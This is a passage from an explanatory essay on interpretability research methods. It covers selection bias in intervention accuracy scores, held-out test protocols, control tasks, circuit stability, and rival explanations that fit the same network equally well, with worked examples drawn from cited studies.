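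50% + 2.9 × 6.25% ≈ 68%,

which is 43 or 44 pairs out of 64. The usual 95% interval for 44 successes runs from 57% to 80%. It excludes chance, so a reader who sees only the winning site would conclude that it carries the variable.

Scoring the winning site on 64 new pairs removes the effect, because the luck that made it win has no influence on the new results. Its expected score is 50% again, and it will reach 44 successes only about once in 500 attempts.

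Selection also inflates the scores of sites that do work. If 20 independent sites each have a true IIA of 80%, the best will score about 89% on 64 pairs. The inflation shrinks with more data. On 1,000 pairs, the best of the 320 useless sites would score less than 55%. The inflation is also smaller if the sites are correlated, as neighbouring layers usually are. If the 320 useless sites behave like 32 independent ones, the best will score about 63% on 64 pairs.

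If researchers have no fresh data, they can raise the threshold. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that uncorrected intervals are too optimistic for the best of several candidates. The simplest remedy it describes is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, a site would need 47 successes out of 64, instead of the 40 needed when only one site is tested. Checking the score repeatedly and stopping when it looks good enough is another kind of leak, so the paper also provides intervals that stay valid when researchers do this.

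A correction for the number of candidates works only if every candidate is counted. Someone who tried three seeds, four subspace sizes and two algorithms at each of 320 sites has tested 7,680 candidates. The correction also accounts only for chance in which pairs were drawn, so it doesn't help if all the pairs share a template.

Neuroscience had a similar problem. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to social emotions. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT model whose weights are random. It compares the model's activations on 300 film-review sentences with whether each review is positive, and finds several correlations that pass the usual 5% threshold.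 The paper calls this the easy case because correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations. Other false findings are far too large to be due to chance, and only a comparison with an untrained network reveals that they are false.

### Unstable circuits give more to choose from

Discovery methods add to the number of candidates because small changes in data or settings can produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new data sets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the discovery on each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size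 would share about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.799.

The choice of settings could matter even more. On the task of completing a year range, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Their overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three connections, yet each disagreed with the full network on about a fifth of the prompts. If a researcher tried both settings and published the circuit with the better test score, a one-point difference would determine which mechanism was reported.

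Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, though they stress that this threshold is tentative. Stability is worth reporting, but it can't replace a held-out test, because a method with a consistent bias will find the same wrong circuit every time.

### Split, freeze and test once

The following protocol prevents each of these leaks. The numbers are for a hypothetical study of indirect object identification with ten templates and 100 names.

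1. Split by family before fitting anything. Put six templates and 60 names in the build set, two templates and 20 names in the tuning set, and one template and ten names in each of two locked test sets. Prompts in each set use only that set's names and templates.
2. Fit the alignment on the build set. Use the tuning set for every choice, including the layer, position, subspace size, seed and high-level model.
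3. Freeze all these choices, together with the list of test pairs and the rule for dropping pairs that the network gets wrong.
4. Write down the output that the high-level model predicts for every test pair, the score with no intervention, and the pass mark.
5. Run the first test set once, and report the result whatever it is.
6. If the result leads to a revision, add that test set to the build set and test the new explanation on the second one.

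The pass mark should account for the sample size. With 64 pairs and a pass mark of 52 successes, an explanation with a true IIA of 85% will fail about one time in six, and one with a true IIA of 70% will pass about 3% of the time. Larger test sets reduce both errors.

Step 6 is easy to neglect because a test set looks the same after it has been used. Suppose a circuit fails on prompts about a kiss, so the researcher adds two attention heads that correct the failures. The score on those prompts must rise because the heads were chosen to raise it. Only new prompts can show whether the heads matter in romantic contexts generally or just in those sentences. Each revision therefore needs its own locked test set, in addition to the one used for the original circuit, so a researcher who expects to make five revisions needs six sets.

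Several studies from 2026 follow parts of this protocol. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, committed to the data split, the layers, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each prediction before computing any held-out result for a model. It reports both misses and passes. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a separate category for predictions that the experiment turned out to be unable to test, so these cannot count as passes. It also reserves three training seeds for a later replication, and nobody has evaluated or plotted the resulting models.

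Replacing a used test is rarer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which is about conflicts between what a language model has learned and the text it receives, uses a series of tests called "lockboxes", each run only once. Before each run, the researchers record the system, data, scoring code and hypotheses, along with a hash of each file (a short code that changes if anyone edits the file). On the first lockbox, their main hypothesis failed on one set of questions and held on another.

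Choices made before the freeze still limit what a result means. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) used development data to choose which type of error to study in models that call external tools. The researchers excluded another type because the two interventions ranked in the opposite order on it. They disclose this, and their sealed test is valid for the type they kept, but the reversed ranking is a reason not to extend the result to the excluded type.

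A frozen file also can't prove that nobody ran the test beforehand. On an openly available model, doing so may take only a few minutes, and it leaves no trace. A hidden test set held by another organisation gives stronger protection.

### A carry test with 64 held-out pairs

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) provides a good example of a test that an explanation fails. The paper studies two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. One had only learned to imitate example answers, and the other had completed all its training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

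The variable is the carry into the tens or hundreds column of a four-digit addition. Suppose the base is 1234 + 2142 = 3376, where the units add up to 6 and nothing carries. The source is 5119 + 1327 = 6446, where they add up to 16 and 1 carries. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the base's answer to 3386. An alignment that copied the source's tens digit instead would give 3346, so this pair separates the two explanations that were confused in the earlier benchmark. An intervention succeeds only if the network gives the complete predicted answer. If the network normally gets the sum right, making no intervention scores 0%, compared with 50% in the example with 320 sites.

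Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs and kept 256 for tuning and 64 for the final test. He screened four layers at two positions each, compared three random seeds for the best site on the tuning set, and then froze the alignment.

| Measure | Imitation training only | All training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IIA on 256 tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| IIA on 64 held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 95% interval for held-out IIA | 0.3–8% | 6–23% |
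| Other digits unchanged on held-out pairs | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out scores correspond to one and eight successes. The intervals in the table use Wilson's formula, because the simpler formula used earlier would put the lower limit for one success below zero. Sixty-four pairs are too few to distinguish an IIA of 6% from one of 23%, but they are enough to reject the alignment, since even the upper limits are very low. The tuning and held-out scores are also close, because selecting among about ten candidates with scores near zero could do little to inflate the tuning scores.

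The held-out pairs follow the same design as the training pairs, so the split is not by family. This is a weakness, because even a score of 95% would have shown little about other kinds of addition problem. It matters much less for a failure, since the alignment did not work even on new pairs of the kind it was trained on.

In a second experiment, Dalton ran a much larger search. He copied all the activations for the last one, two or eight tokens before the calculation, at one of 31 depths, instead of learning a subspace. He ranked the resulting 93 configurations on only 16 problems. If he had scored them by how often they moved the digit in the right direction, the best of 93 useless, independent configurations would have reached about 80% by chance. On 64 new problems, the leading configuration favoured the predicted digit in 42.2% of cases and never produced the complete answer. It failed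 all the checks he had specified in advance.

Dalton then tried the same configurations on problems that the models had worked through in their own words. Only 15 of 128 pairs had complete solutions with a clear place to make the swap. On these pairs, the swap did push the model towards the predicted digit. He calls this result exploratory because the main test had failed and the sample was small. It is a reason to run a new test on new pairs, and he doesn't use it to defend the explanation.

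### Control tasks

A fresh test set prevents lucky choices from counting as evidence, but a flexible method can still pass the test by learning the task itself, even if the network hasn't learned it. One check is to run the method on an untrained network. Another is a control task, which keeps the trained network but replaces the real task with an arbitrary one that the network has no reason to have learned.

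Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for probes. Their main example is predicting a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The only way to predict these tags is to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then subtracted one accuracy from the other:

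selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the largest one can memorise almost any set of tags. These scores come from sentences the probes didn't train on, so random tags can be predicted with 92.8% accuracy on new sentences just because the words are familiar. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can only guess the random tag of a word it has never seen. Holding out words would therefore reduce the control accuracy to chance. For the same reason, new names test an alignment map more strictly than new sentences with old names.

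Selectivity does not measure how much of the score comes from the network, because a probe that could have memorised the tags may still have relied on real grammatical information. The subtraction also assumes that success on the control task comes from the probe alone, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective.

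*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applied control tasks to interventions. Its benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. With "The author near the senators" as the base and "The authors near the senators" as the source, a successful swap changes the next word from "is" to "are". The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap multiplies the odds of the source's word against the base's word. If the odds go from 100 to 1 against "are" to 100 to 1 in favour, that factor is 10,000 and the score is 9.2.

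The control task repeats the whole experiment with the two answers replaced by "dog" and "give". The table gives the averages for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each method finds a single direction in the network's activations. For difference in means, that direction is the average activation for one answer minus the average for the other.

| Method | Score on the real tasks | Selectivity |
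| --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but the adjustment removes three quarters of it, leaving DAS below the probe. DAS had the highest score on the real tasks in all nine model sizes tested, but it had the highest selectivity only in the three smallest. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of its advantage comes from training on the network's outputs.

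The comparison is somewhat unfair to DAS. A probe learns only to tell the two kinds of sentence apart, so renaming the answers leaves its direction unchanged, and there is no particular reason for that direction to favour "dog" or "give". DAS, however, is retrained on the new words. The control therefore measures how well DAS can produce an arbitrary output when trained to do so. It doesn't show that DAS did the same on the real tasks. The control also preserves the real distinction between singular and plural, so subtracting its score corrects for the ability to attach new outputs to a distinction, whereas subtracting the score on random tags corrects for the ability to memorise words.

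*CausalGym* has two small test-set leaks. Its 400 training examples and 100 test examples don't overlap, but both were made by filling the same templates from the same lists. The score also uses the position in each layer that did best on the test examples. This second leak probably adds little to the score, since random directions had the same advantage and never scored above 0.05.

A control task works best when it targets a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states from the same position, so that position still predicts the label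 but nothing else about the state does. All 50 probes in the main results did better than their controls.

### Searches that optimise faithfulness

An automated search can use a small set of prompts thousands of times, so it can exploit their peculiarities much more thoroughly than a person choosing a layer can. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained a reinforcement learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The agent starts with the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest and removes some at each step. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks and falls if faithfulness drops below a target. Removing 30 connections adds 0.01 to the reward, and letting faithfulness fall 0.002 below the target subtracts 0.01.

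The agent trained on 12 behaviours, which were variants of indirect object identification, completing a range of years and predicting a function's next parameter. Khadka then applied it, without further training, to seven new behaviours, including country capitals, acronyms and simple syllogisms. The circuits it found had a faithfulness of 0.997 for choosing a gendered pronoun and 0.826 for a simple syllogism.

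The agent is not trained on these behaviours, but while searching for each circuit it is given attribution scores and the remaining circuit's faithfulness after every cut. It makes about 17 attempts per behaviour of up to 150 steps each, or roughly 2,500 evaluations, and Khadka keeps the most faithful circuit. The experiment is evidence that the pruning skill transfers to new behaviours. However, each behaviour has only 20 prompt pairs, and Khadka describes no separate pairs for scoring the result, so each circuit's faithfulness is still a build score.

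Khadka recognises that a circuit could satisfy the reward without being real, and adds three checks. The first two show that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and that random circuits of the same size have no faithfulness. These results are reassuring, but a circuit that works only on those 20 pairs could pass both checks on the same pairs. The third check compares the circuits with components identified by other researchers, which were available for six behaviours, and finds that the circuits contain 42 of the 44.

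This last check is independent of the reward, but it may be easy to pass. The network has 158 components in this analysis, and even the smallest of the seven circuits has 480 connections, or about six connection ends per component. If one connection is enough for a component to count, a random circuit of that size would contain many of the published components too. Khadka could measure this with the random circuits he already has. He could also easily generate more prompts from the same templates and score each finished circuit on pairs that the agent never used.

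## What a pass or a failure shows

Even a clean held-out result needs interpreting, because some explanations are stronger claims than others. Geiger, Harding and Icard distinguish the claim that a network implements an algorithm from the claim that the algorithm explains what the network does.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

For implementation, they accept any invertible alignment map, however complicated. They also accept the consequence that, by the theorem on arbitrary maps, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task. They do so because such a map gives real control, letting someone set the algorithm's variables inside the network, one at a time, and always get the predicted answer. But they don't think that every true claim of this kind explains much.

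One of their examples is a small system for hierarchical equality that works out B1 (whether x1 = x2) but never uses it. It computes the answer from all four objects in a single step, so it has no separate record of B2 (whether x3 = x4). A map can still supply one by counting B2 as True whenever B1 and the answer agree, since the answer is True exactly when B1 and B2 agree.

All the swaps succeed because the map overwrites the answer. In the first worked swap, the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (C, A, B, B). The base run has B1 = True and the answer False, so B2 is False under the map. The swap sets B1 to False. B2 stays False only if B1 and the answer still differ, so the map also changes the answer to True. The algorithm predicts True as well, and the same reasoning works for every other pair.

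Many people would say that this single-step system doesn't really carry out the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about good explanation, which should help predict behaviour in new cases. They imagine a child who has learned the task with shapes as the first pair and faces as the second, and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child compares each pair separately, a version with arrows in place of faces should be easy, because only the comparison of the arrows is new. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to represent "same" represented at most "same face". There is no reason to expect the single-step system to succeed with arrows, because it doesn't compare the pairs separately.

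Geiger, Harding and Icard expect alignments to transfer better if they are native to the network, meaning that they use the representations the network itself works with. On a new input, the network has to give the variable the right value, in the form that its later steps use. If the alignment describes that form, there is reason to expect it to keep working. If the variable exists only because of a complicated map fitted to shapes and faces, success with arrows would be luck. The argument is plausible, but nobody has a measure of how native an alignment is, and they expect the right class of maps to differ between systems and tasks.

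Geiger, Harding and Icard largely concede the rival view that a claim about one fixed behaviour needs no wider test. For one network at one time, with an exact list of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what anyone could demand beyond a causal match. But they argue that researchers are almost never in that position. Researchers see only a sample of what a network does, often want to know how it will behave after more training, and study tasks that nobody has fully defined.

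A claim about a fixed behaviour is exempt only from tests on new kinds of input. It still needs testing on fresh swaps unless a researcher can run every swap the claim covers. That is possible with 81 inputs, which give 6,561 swaps of a variable, but a million inputs give too many swaps to run them all.

### Predicting which answers will be right

If explanations help predict behaviour in new cases, someone should be able to use one for that purpose. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

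1. Use DAS to align a variable on ordinary prompts.
2. Take a new prompt as the source.
3. Copy the variable's state from that run into runs on several ordinary prompts that the network answers correctly.
4. Measure how consistently the edited runs give the answer that the high-level model predicts. More consistent results mean that the answer to the new prompt is more likely to be right.

If the network has processed the new prompt in its usual way, the copied state should work in familiar surroundings.

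The five tasks were indirect object identification, price brackets, the RAVEL facts, exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the instruction-following task UnlearnHP. The researchers changed each task in two ways that should not matter, such as writing prices in another currency or adding typing errors. They compared their method with the network's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score is the AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table covers six of the ten settings and uses the best of four versions of the confidence measure.

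| Task and change | Network's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
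| Exam questions, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instructions, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. The advantage is large for prices and names, where researchers know the algorithm fairly well, but for the reworded instructions it is 0.033, less than the standard deviation of the result (0.056).

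Testing only on unchanged price prompts would have favoured the probe, which scored 0.955 against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. With a new currency format, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. A probe trained on the aligned variable's own state also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693, so the swaps themselves seem to add something beyond knowing where the variable is.

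Alignments with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some alignments in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes the variables in these alignments easily, whether or not it then answers correctly. In the price task, for instance, it might check the lower bound properly and then make a mistake in a later step. When alignments have similar IIA, they recommend choosing the one that best predicts correctness.

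These results support the link between causal explanation and prediction, but the method predicts only whether the network's answer will be right, not what the answer will be. All the alignments were also linear, so the experiment doesn't show that native alignments transfer better than contrived ones. A direct test would repeat the experiment with a deep reversible map that has the same IIA as the linear alignments on ordinary prompts.

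### Ranking image classifiers by their circuits

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ask a related question about whole models. ("OOD" means out of distribution.) For each image classifier, they extract a separate circuit for every class in every visual style, then compare the circuits as graphs. If S(i, j) is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another, their score is

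score = average of S(i, i) − average of S(i, j) for i ≠ j.

A classifier scores well if its circuits for each class stay the same across styles and its circuits for different classes are distinct. In an invented example, a classifier's dog circuits for photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.8 and its horse circuits 0.7, which average 0.75. The similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.25. The score is the difference, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

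The researchers computed this score for 48 classifiers, using only the styles in the training data, and compared it with accuracy on a style left out of training. The rank correlation was 0.88 on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and 0.82 and 0.79 on two larger benchmarks. CKA, a standard way to compare activations, reached 0.58 on PACS. Validation accuracy on the training styles is a more useful baseline because researchers already have it, and it reached 0.73 on PACS and 0.68 and 0.62 on the larger benchmarks. The circuits therefore add information, but validation accuracy alone predicts much of the ranking.

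This study provides little evidence on whether passing a swap test predicts success elsewhere. Its score involves no interchange interventions and no high-level algorithm, so no explanation passed or failed. Banerjee and colleagues found that classifiers with stable circuits tend to be more accurate on an unfamiliar style. They prove that the ranking by circuit score stabilizes as the number of styles grows. They assume that this ranking matches the ranking by accuracy, and they check that assumption on the same benchmarks.

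The training method could also affect both circuit stability and accuracy. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way cluster at the low end of both measures, and those trained with invariant risk minimisation cluster at the high end. But the correlation between stability and accuracy remains between 0.89 and 0.96 among classifiers trained with the same method, so the training method can't fully explain it.

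### Reading a failure

Suppose an explanation fails on new inputs that the network still answers correctly. The explanation may have been false all along, but the swaps used to build it happened not to reveal the error. It may be true of the original inputs but stated too broadly. Or the network may use another mechanism on the new inputs. The last two possibilities overlap, because a network that succeeds outside an explanation's scope must be using some other mechanism. They differ in whether the researcher can describe that mechanism or only knows where the explanation stops working.

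Refitting a failed explanation on the new inputs helps to show whether the network uses a different algorithm or the same one in a different location. For example, an explanation might score 95% on prompts with names and 50% on prompts with letters. If a new alignment for the same algorithm reaches 94% on fresh letter prompts, the network still uses that algorithm and only its location has changed. If the old algorithm stays at 50% after refitting and a different one reaches 94%, the network has probably changed mechanism. The GPT-2 circuits that worked for names but not for letters may have failed for either reason, since a circuit doesn't specify an algorithm.

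A false explanation can look like one that holds within a limited scope. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 small to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are simple conditions that are each true half the time. They then deliberately tested a crude explanation, in which a site in layer 7 carries the final answer, and its IIA was about 78%.

The site seems to carry only c. If so, a swap always succeeds when c is True in the source, since the answer is then True whatever a and b are. When c is False in the source, the swap succeeds only if "a and b" has the same value in the base and the source, which is true for 10 of the 16 equally likely combinations. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 10/16 ≈ 81%, close to the measured score.

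When a claim fails on some inputs, it is worth looking for a missing variable before restricting the claim's scope. A researcher could narrow the claim here to "the site carries the answer when a and b are not both true", and it would pass on any number of new inputs of that kind, because the answer there is c. But "the site carries c" explains both the successes and the failures without a condition. The pattern of failures led Li and colleagues to "a and b" as a separate variable, and repeating the procedure on that variable led them to a.

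### Narrowing the scope

When no better variable turns up, a narrower claim may be the right response. Li and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find the best alignment available.
3. Link two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions.
4. Search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link.
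5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

In one application of the method, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads a list of ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answers a question about one of them. The proposed explanation is that the model records the relevant statement's position and retrieves the answer from there. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The largest group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one.

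A classifier that uses only the position of the statement gives the rule that the explanation applies to positions 1, 2, 3 and 10. On unseen prompts that satisfy this rule, IIA was 90%. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features reached 98%, but its rule is much harder to state. A fair comparison also needs the share of prompts that each rule accepts.

Pîslar and colleagues use a similar graph to assign inputs to the algorithms in their combined models. For each algorithm, their procedure adds inputs to a group, starting with those whose swaps succeed best, and stops before the group's IIA falls below a chosen target. It assigns the largest group to its algorithm, then repeats on the remaining inputs until it can assign no more.

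One test used a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate 64 logical expressions. When the required interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100%, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, single algorithms covered all inputs, so combining them made no difference.

The share of inputs covered overstates how much of the behaviour these combinations explain, because the procedure scores only swaps between inputs in the same group. In the 88% case, neither algorithm alone covers half of the inputs, so each group contains fewer than 32 of the 56 covered inputs. Swaps within such groups make up at most about 38% of all possible swaps between different inputs.

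### When narrowing becomes fitting

Both methods choose the scope by looking at which swaps succeed, so a high IIA inside that scope partly results from that choice. Chance is a minor part of the problem, because if swaps between 64 inputs succeeded at random half the time, a group in which every swap succeeded would rarely have more than five members. Swaps that should change nothing matter far more, because they succeed even at a site with no effect.

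Suppose someone claims that such a site carries the answer in a true-or-false task. Grouping the inputs by which swaps succeed then separates those whose answer is True from those whose answer is False. Each group has an IIA of 100%, and together they cover every input, even though the explanation is entirely wrong.

This affects the results for the logical expressions, where the variables have two equally common values. The 32 inputs that share a value would form a perfect group even at a site with no effect. A second variable could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, bringing the total to 75%. The combination that covers 75% therefore does no better than two useless alignments could, while the one that covers 88% does somewhat better.

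Li and colleagues' results on RAVEL have the same weakness. They trained an alignment for a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B, and its held-out IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting the cities produced groups that were mostly English-speaking or mostly Spanish-speaking, with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the alignment separates a few major languages. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another shouldn't change anything, so an alignment with no effect would give the same groups.

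The rule about statement positions holds up much better. If its four positions are equally common, about three quarters of the swaps within its scope should change the answer, so the unedited network would score about 25%. With the edits, the measured score was 90%.

Narrowing an explanation's scope is a real refinement if someone can tell whether an input is in scope without running a swap on it, and if the explanation clearly beats the unedited network on fresh inputs within that scope. A list of the inputs that happened to work meets neither condition. Pîslar and colleagues' partition is such a list, because it covers all 64 inputs and has no rule for new ones. It is acceptable as a description of that finite task, but it predicts nothing beyond the task. Li and colleagues' classifier addresses this problem, although they tested it on the same kind of prompts they had sorted. A rule written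 after a held-out failure needs a fresh test set, like any other revision.

Each new condition also narrows the explanation's use. An explanation of how a network retrieves the first three items and the last item of a list may be correct, but it leaves out what the network does with a typical item.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass rules out only the explanations that would have failed the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many can remain by searching very small networks for every explanation that meets the usual standards. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or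 it could check separately for each input being true without the other.

A test of two candidate algorithms found 159 different alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. A search in the other direction, starting from circuits, found 85 in the network that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, there were 535.8 consistent ways to read a circuit's neurons as logical steps, which gives about 45,500 further explanations.

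As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of perfect alignments, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can hold redundant copies of a variable, in which case both may be right. Exclusive or is also an easy test to pass because, apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source for each variable. Even so, two different algorithms that both align perfectly with one network do conflict, and no held-out input of the same kind could settle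 the conflict.

The researchers acknowledge that large language models may differ from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, and many can do so equally well. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but predict the same results. On this view, any of the 159 alignments would be acceptable for the exclusive-or network on its four inputs.

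The choice between rival explanations matters when someone relies on one outside the tested inputs or uses it to decide which neurons to edit. In these experiments, simplicity never singled out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network's state and to give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out. Testing swaps for which the remaining explanations predict different results can also rule some of them out.

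When several explanations pass, the safest conclusions are the ones they all share. If every alignment that passed placed the same variable in the same neuron, a researcher could be fairly confident about that neuron's role without knowing which complete algorithm was right.
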